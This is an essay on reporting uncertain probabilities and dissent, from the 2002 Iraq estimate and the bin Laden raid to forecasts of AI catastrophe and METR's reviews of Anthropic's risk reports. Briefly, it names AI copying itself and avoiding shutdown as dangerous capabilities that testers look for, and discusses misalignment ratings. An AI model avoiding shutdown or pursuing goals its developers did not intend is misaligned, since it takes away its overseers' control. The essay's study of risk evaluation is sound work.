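The US Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was a joint assessment written shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. They considered its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges that enrich uranium, to be compelling evidence. Three offices disagreed about different things:

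- The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not make a compelling case for a coordinated nuclear programme, and refused to predict when Iraq might have a weapon.
- The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq had restarted the programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it.
- The US Air Force's intelligence director did not accept that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. Their small size suggested reconnaissance.

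The State Department bureau explained that it relied on the Energy Department's technical experts, who considered the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges and thought artillery rockets a far more likely use. It also noted that Iraq had made little effort to keep the purchases secret. An attentive reader could tell from this that the nuclear case depended heavily on the tubes, and who doubted that they were meant for centrifuges.

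Few members of Congress seem to have read the estimate closely. The bureau's main dissent was at the end of the summary, but its view that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was in an annex, on page 84. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* disputes that figure, because the Senate Intelligence Committee says it has no record of who read the document. In The Hill's survey, 22 senators said they had read it all, which is still less than a quarter of the Senate. The Senate approved the use of force by 77 votes to 23.

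The unclassified version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), dropped "We judge that" from the start of the first judgement, so an opinion read like a fact. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not say which agencies they worked for. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a Senate committee sharply criticised such changes. One of its examples was the removal of an admission that analysts had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. The Parliament of Australia later printed the declassified judgements with the missing words highlighted.

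Some later classified and official work also omitted the uranium dissent. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* cites a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration as an example.

We can't know whether Congress would have voted differently if more members had studied the dissents. The dissents also didn't address every error in the estimate, because agencies don't write dissenting notes about assumptions they all share. No agency objected to the high-confidence judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite Robert Jervis's argument that analysts went wrong partly because they found it so plausible that Saddam Hussein would want such weapons.

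### The bin Laden briefing

By early 2011, the CIA had followed an al-Qaeda courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. One of the families living there never went out. Its size and the children's ages matched what analysts expected of Osama bin Laden's family, but nobody had seen him. President Obama's advisers gave him very different estimates of the chance that bin Laden was inside.

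| Source of estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there | What may have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| CIA team leader | 95% | Long involvement in the search |
| Most advisers | about 80% | |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% | Experience of the mistaken estimate on Iraq |
| Late review by outside analysts | 40–60% | Doubt that bin Laden would risk so many visitors |

These figures come from later accounts, which differ in places, and some put the lowest estimate at 30%. In CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, recalls the review's range and says he assumed the mission was off when he heard "40%". The Associated Press (2011) reported the reviewers' doubt about visitors.

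Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Morell as saying that the advisers all had the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience. Morell had worked on the Iraq estimate, and ABC News' *President Obama Tells Vanity Fair He Was Prepared to Have Bin Laden* (2012) quotes him calling the case for Iraq's weapons "much stronger" than the case for bin Laden's presence.

Obama told the meeting that it was "50-50". He later complained that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. He called it "a 55/45 situation" in an interview with 60 Minutes (2011) days after the raid. He approved the operation on 29 April, and bin Laden was there, but one outcome doesn't prove that the team leader's 95% was the best estimate.

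### The case for one combined probability

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a president who must act now needs a single probability. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, but you can't tell the urns apart. Your chance of winning is 60%, the average of the two. Acting as if it were 50% would give the first urn more weight for no reason. If you thought the 80% figure was twice as credible as the 40% figure, your chance would be 67%.

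By the same reasoning, an adviser who reports a range of 40–80%, with no part more plausible than another, implies an estimate of 60%. Averaging four of the figures Obama heard (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) gives 69%, well above his "50-50". Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he gave the low estimates too much weight, perhaps out of caution. They think caution should affect the threshold for acting, not the probability estimate.

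They want analysts to convey their uncertainty by reporting an estimate's responsiveness, meaning how far it might move if the president waited for more information. They give three scenarios in which the chance that bin Laden is there is 70% today but might change within a month. The last column shows the expected benefit of waiting, assuming a raid is worthwhile only if the chance is above 55%. The benefit is measured on a scale where the difference in value between a raid that finds him and one that doesn't is 1.

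| Scenario | Possible estimates in a month | Benefit of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Little new information | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 0 |
| Small changes | 0% (5% chance), 50% (20%) or 80% (75%) | 0.04 |
| Possible proof | 0% (15% chance), 70% (50%) or 100% (35%) | 0.08 |

In the first scenario, every possible new estimate would still justify a raid, so the president gains nothing by waiting. In the third, there is a 15% chance of learning that the raid would be futile. The real situation was closest to the first. CIA director Leon Panetta told Obama that the agency was unlikely to learn much more soon. Delay was also risky, because rising temperatures would soon limit the helicopters, and missing the first half of May could have meant waiting four months, during which word might leak.

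The spread between experts' estimates is a poor guide to how readily new information will change them. The estimates from Obama's advisers differed by at least 55 percentage points but were unlikely to change soon. The centres tracking asteroid 2024 YR4 gave similar estimates, which fell sharply within days.

Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that averaging can fail when analysts have different evidence. In one of their examples, two analysts start from a 5% chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. If they shared what they knew, both would probably go higher than 40%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, updating the original odds on both gives 84%.

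The argument also applies only to the probability of a yes-or-no event, not to quantities. Friedman and Zeckhauser say it would be wrong to reduce a range of possible casualties to one number. Climate sensitivity is a quantity too, so a government planning sea defences needs the 2.5–4°C range as well as the best estimate of 3°C.

### What does the combined figure hide?

In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay rejects their reading of the meeting. He argues that by "50-50" Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. This is plausible because, when Obama spoke of 55/45, he immediately explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was in the compound. The meeting is therefore weak evidence that a range of estimates made the president miscalculate.

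More importantly, the separate estimates can show which assumptions the answer depends on. Obama could have asked how anyone knew that bin Laden would avoid visitors, or whether Morell's experience of Iraq was relevant. A figure of 69% would have prompted neither question. It would also have hidden who made each estimate, which matters if one estimator has expertise the others lack. Suppose seven agencies had estimated the chance that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges, with six at 80% and the Energy Department at 20%. The average would be 71%, which would not show that the agency with the relevant technical experts disagreed.

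Friedman and Zeckhauser would answer that analysts should give better-informed estimates more weight, and that they can judge credibility better than a president can. They are probably right about most presidents, but a reader who sees only the result can't check the weights. Friedman and Zeckhauser discount the low estimate at Abbottabad because, they say, it came from a "red team" instructed to argue against the evidence. The Associated Press describes the late review as a fresh look by terrorism experts, which would deserve more weight. In CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*, Morell mentions an earlier CIA review by four analysts from outside its counterterrorism center, who thought bin Laden was there but were less confident than the original team. The four estimates average 69% with the 40% estimate and 78% without it, so the dispute about one team's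 instructions can change the average by nine points.

Publishing the separate estimates also has a drawback, since McRaven seized on the lowest number he heard. But a report can put the combined probability first and still explain the main dissent. Friedman recommended a weighted average with a clear statement of confidence in a radio interview with WUSF (2014). Obama's advisers could have told him that the chance was about 70% and unlikely to change much within a month. They could have added that the reviewers' estimate was lower mainly because the reviewers doubted that bin Laden would accept so many visitors.

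## How far apart are forecasts of catastrophic AI risk?

Groups of forecasters have differed by a factor of more than 100 over the chance of an AI catastrophe, and many of their forecasts run to 2050 or 2100. By contrast, President Obama's advisers differed by a factor of two or three over the chance that bin Laden was in the compound, and the raid soon settled the question.

### A pilot survey with two answers

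In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts. They questioned 8 experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and 10 superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments.

Participants forecast whether AI progress would speed up about threefold, meaning that "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power behind a model with the efficiency of its algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. The median expert gave this speed-up a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians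 were 20.5% and 18%, so a test result showing that ability would remove most of the disagreement about speed.

The survey also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For all four, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. For example, if estimates of 18.5% and 0.3% both double, to 37% and 0.6%, the difference in percentage points also doubles.

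Those two figures fit the reported medians. Pooling them by taking their mean gives 9.4%, which is half the experts' figure and about 31 times the superforecasters'. Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead gives about 2.5%, which is about a seventh of the experts' figure and eight times the superforecasters'. On the town's flood scale, the experts' estimate would be "high", the superforecasters' "low" and the mean "moderate", which matches neither group's median.

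The median of all 18 people's estimates would depend on how many came from each group. There were ten superforecasters and eight experts, so if every superforecaster gave a lower estimate than every expert, the median would fall between the two highest superforecaster estimates. With eight superforecasters and ten experts, it would fall between the two lowest expert estimates.

The groups also gave different reasons for their forecasts. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, had arrived. Superforecasters were split on this and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. METR warns that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, which makes some of the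 medians fragile. The pilot is decent evidence of a large gap but poor evidence of its exact size.

### Eight weeks of argument

An earlier project tested whether people this far apart could persuade one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

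The forecasts concerned an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that would, for at least a million years, keep the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The extreme definition doesn't explain the gap either. When the question was whether more than 60% of humans would die within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

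Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

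There is a mathematical reason why such numbers tend to be small. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose both sides see a 20% chance that testers will find the dangerous capabilities:

| | Today | If testers find them | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 20% | 40% | 15% |
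| Sceptic | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 19 | 37 | 14.5 |

The two future gaps average 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 14.5 = 19 points, the same as today's gap. A question can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is. In this project, different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to longer-term expectations and deeper differences in outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals to extinction. Worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90%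 among sceptics and 88% among worried participants. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in that time. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing, but a severity rating with a deadline of 2100 would make it look like a dispute about how dangerous AI is.

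Some sceptics also thought their own estimates were alarmingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response, because both were easily above an acceptable threshold.

The project had only 22 participants, and the organisers recruited them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap does not show how divided forecasters are in general. The fact that the gap hardly narrowed is more informative, because the participants had time, goodwill and a good grasp of the opposing case.

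### Has either side forecast better so far?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. An evaluator could give one group's estimates more weight if that group had a clearly better forecasting record. The tournament is the best test of whether either group has one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores on the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

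Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

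Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

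Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-run risk. Individual forecasters did worse than they would have by always predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Success on such questions is therefore weak evidence of who would foresee an event that broke every trend, and the lack of correlation doesn't show that both views of 2100 are equally good.

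The tournament also scored people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that those who did this best gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This may mean that people who understand the other side's arguments end up with lower estimates. Or it may show only that low estimates were more common, since people who assume others think as they do will score well if their own view is common.

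Worried forecasters can do well on near-term questions too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. So far, an evaluator has no good reason to discard either group's long-run estimates based on their forecasting records.

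### Why did forecasts of biological risk converge?

Estimates narrowed much more in a study of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after they learned the results of a randomised trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had mid-2025 language models.

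| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, so AI had given the novices no clear help.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. At first the median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the estimates covered a much narrower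 range.

Parry and colleagues credit the results and the peers' forecasts together, so their study can't show how much people learned from the results and how much they copied their peers. But people who learn from a result should move in the direction it points, with those it surprised most moving furthest, while people who copy should move towards the middle from both sides, whatever the result was.

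The trial was reassuring, so the 26 people who lowered their estimates may well have learned from it. The trial is a less likely reason for the nine people who raised theirs, who could have been responding to other people's higher estimates. Neither explanation fits the 15 forecasters who had been most accurate about the trial. Six of them (40%) lowered their estimates of an outbreak, the same share as in the whole group, although the results should have surprised them less. Their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, but copying the group would probably have raised it. With 15 people, much of this could be chance.

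A better design would reveal the trial's results first, collect new estimates, and only then show everyone the others' numbers. If the estimates moved closer together after the results were revealed, that would reflect shared evidence. Further narrowing after people saw each other's numbers might still be sensible if the others knew more, but it would make the estimates less independent. It is also hard to know whom to copy, since the virologists knew the most about viruses but made the worst forecasts of the trial.

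The METR pilot is a clearer example of evidence reducing disagreement. The same people estimated the chance of acceleration with and without an imagined test result, and the gap between the groups was 12 percentage points without the result and 2.5 with it. Imitation can't easily explain the difference, because it would have affected both answers.

The biological forecasts may also have converged more easily because the disagreement was less deep. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, found that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities. Leading generalist forecasters gave similar answers. A trial can test whether novices manage to grow cells, but in 2023 no comparable experiment existed for whether AI would come to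 dominate the world by 2045 or 2450.

### The expert panel in 2026

Since 2025, the institute has surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in the experts' first forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A report that gave only the spread of the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

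The old gap between experts and superforecasters on AI progress has nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

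Actual AI progress probably accounts for some of the change in opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted the best AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

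The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, turned to catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the event is one directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
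| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters are evidently not complacent about AI in general. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for the larger catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the groups have also converged on extreme harm.

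Other published figures for 2026 seem inconsistent because they refer to different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the panel's estimates, made without assuming any particular speed of progress, with a 25% chance of extinction attributed to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. It also introduces AIRO, a set of leading AI models that forecast catastrophes automatically, and Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) gives some of AIRO's results. A separate panel of 272 experts, convened by two MIT groups, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

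| Source | What counts as the event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts | the same | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO's models | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2050 | under 5% |
| Dario Amodei | human extinction | next few decades | 25% |
| MIT panel | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | over 10% for each of 18 risks |

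The MIT panel's figures and LEAP's 0.3% could both be right, since a $100 billion cyberattack would count toward the panel's figures but not LEAP's. Amodei's 25% and the LEAP experts' 2% do conflict. Extinction is the narrower event, so it should have the lower probability over the same period, and a somewhat later deadline could hardly explain such a large difference. AIRO has its own row but is only partly independent evidence, because its models have probably learned from what human forecasters wrote.

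### How wording changes the answer

Critics found a fault in one of LEAP's first questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match. The institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress.

titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The panelist should then predict a vote share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, well above the 23% probability. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the survey's 23% figure measures. The institute corrected its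 wording but defended the format, because it can score a prediction about votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid".

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the survey's slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which could have pulled answers upwards. One of the survey's researchers replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI's progress since then has weakened the objection. The critique also cites an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, far more than any gap between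 experts and superforecasters.

AI researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded, though much less. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of the researchers they surveyed, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that such numbers are guesses that look like measurements, since no validated model produces them, and that governments should not use them to justify restricting people's freedom. The wording effects support the first claim. The second is less convincing, because a government that ignores the risk is also acting on a guess that the probability is too low to matter. The essay objects only to estimates of existential risk, and Arvind Narayanan, one of its writers, advises the LEAP panel.

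Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. Harford notes that "set a deadline and wait" is a poor way to score a prediction that everyone will die, but that smaller losses of life or money can be observed and may reveal something about larger ones. For questions that are hard to score, titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probability and, separately, for a prediction about the panel that the institute can score later.

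## How do AI developers and outside evaluators report risk when they disagree?

AI developers seldom publish the probability that one of their systems will cause a catastrophe. They test what the system can do and report a level, such as "High" or "low", and outside evaluators may then say whether they agree. Twice in 2026, METR accepted the level that the developer Anthropic had given to the risk from automated research, but each time it also had an objection that the level could not show.

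### How does a test result become a level?

Most developers' frameworks follow roughly the same steps:

1. The developer describes a capability that would make some severe harm possible, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.
2. It chooses tests that a model with this capability should pass.
3. It compares the results with a threshold, which puts the model at a level.
4. The level determines which safeguards the developer needs before it releases the model or, at the highest levels, before it continues development.

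The risk levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe what a model could do, and only indirectly how likely harm is. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. For example, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, said its own results supported it. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research. But the test was easier than a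 real attack in some ways, because the models' safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, so the test seems to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

This is strong evidence about capability but much weaker evidence about how often such an attack would succeed against a company whose staff are watching the network. The word "Critical" does not convey this difference.

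Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) draws a yellow line at early warning signs and a red line at risks the lab considers intolerable. Models in the green zone can go into routine use, models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and models in the red zone require suspending development or release. The lab placed none of the models it tested in the red zone, but for biological and chemical risks it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone.

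Under some frameworks, being unable to rule out a capability is enough to raise the level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. It had ruled out the relevant capabilities for earlier models but could not clearly do so for Claude Opus 4.

Such a rule is the cost–loss rule with a low threshold, and it makes sense if missing a danger would be far worse than adding some unnecessary safeguards. But one level then covers very different situations. Suppose a developer rules out a capability only if there is less than a 5% chance that the model has it. Models with a 6% chance and a 90% chance get the same level, and so does a model that nobody has had time to test properly. A 10.0 in the US vulnerability database can be ambiguous in the same way.

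Ruling out a dangerous capability also gets harder as models improve. Once a model passes nearly all of a developer's tests for that capability, the tests can no longer show that the model lacks it, and the developer has to look for other evidence.

### Sixteen members of staff

By February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative. In its risk report that month, Anthropic still concluded that the model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The company argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It treated AI research, the field it knew best, as an early proxy for other fields. Its main evidence was an internal survey of 16 staff.

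METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the survey's most important question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Staff would all have chosen that answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%, and a larger survey with the same options would have had the same problem. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

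Five of the 16 participants had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

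METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure could still bias the result, because it could only lower the count of worried staff. Some people who ticked "unlikely" may have misread the question too, but nobody asked them to reconsider.

METR had other objections to the survey. Staff could see from its title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model reached Anthropic's next safety level, and the key question was in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Because of its own trials of AI's effect on programmers, METR also doubted that people can judge such effects well.

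It also found a gap in the argument. A model that cannot fully automate research may still speed it up dramatically. If AI did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could become much faster and bring the same dangers.

METR gave separate verdicts on the reasoning behind each claim, the information provided and whether the claim was right. Its updated review rated these three claims as follows:

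| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe through automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

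METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the original report had been its only evidence.

Both organisations rated the risk "very low", so the mean, median and maximum of their ratings would also have been "very low". That combined rating would have described the risk fairly but left out the finding that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk was that low. Intelligence agencies avoid this omission by stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. The finding mattered most for the next model. A new model has not had months of public use when it is released, and if outside tests were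 not ready either, a survey like this one might be the only support for its rating.

In another respect, the agreement was better evidence than it looked. Anthropic relied mostly on its staff's opinions and METR mostly on its own tests and the public record, so the two verdicts shared less evidence than if METR had only reread the staff survey.

METR published two versions of the review. The original lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue with the information provided. The updated version omits the issue and rates the information "sufficient" because Anthropic was expected to correct its report. METR advised readers to use the original, which records a disagreement that the correction would otherwise have hidden.

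### Had AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research?

In the second case, statements from Anthropic and METR appear to contradict each other. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In November METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

A factor of two mattered because Anthropic had made it a threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI let it fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more.)

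Anthropic's August report covered the period up to mid-July. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated R&D stayed at "low", though with less conviction. However, the February report had used both "low" and "very low" for this risk, so this rating may also have risen.

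In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the rating, accepting that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On the same day, 5 November, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews.

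The two organisations and their critics published at least seven descriptions of the pace:

| Source | What it describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public August report | Research speed with AI's help, compared with no AI | "not yet" 2 |
| Anthropic, private August report | Its central estimate for the same threshold | just below 2 |
| METR, from figures in the private report | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
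| Anthropic, technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | Growth in benchmark scores, compared with the earlier trend | 1.7 |
| METR, November | The same, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, November | Overall progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | Benchmark growth, allowing for one unusually large model | 1.4 |

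*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the private August figures, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) contains the comparison with the Haiku report.

#### Different quantities

Anthropic's public statement compared its research with what the company could do without AI, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports the same comparison. METR's headline figure compared the present with the past, so it includes every reason for faster progress, such as new staff or better methods.

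METR's figures allow a rough conversion. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the increase is 1. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of it, so other causes contributed 0.2, and the pace without AI's contribution would have been 1.2:

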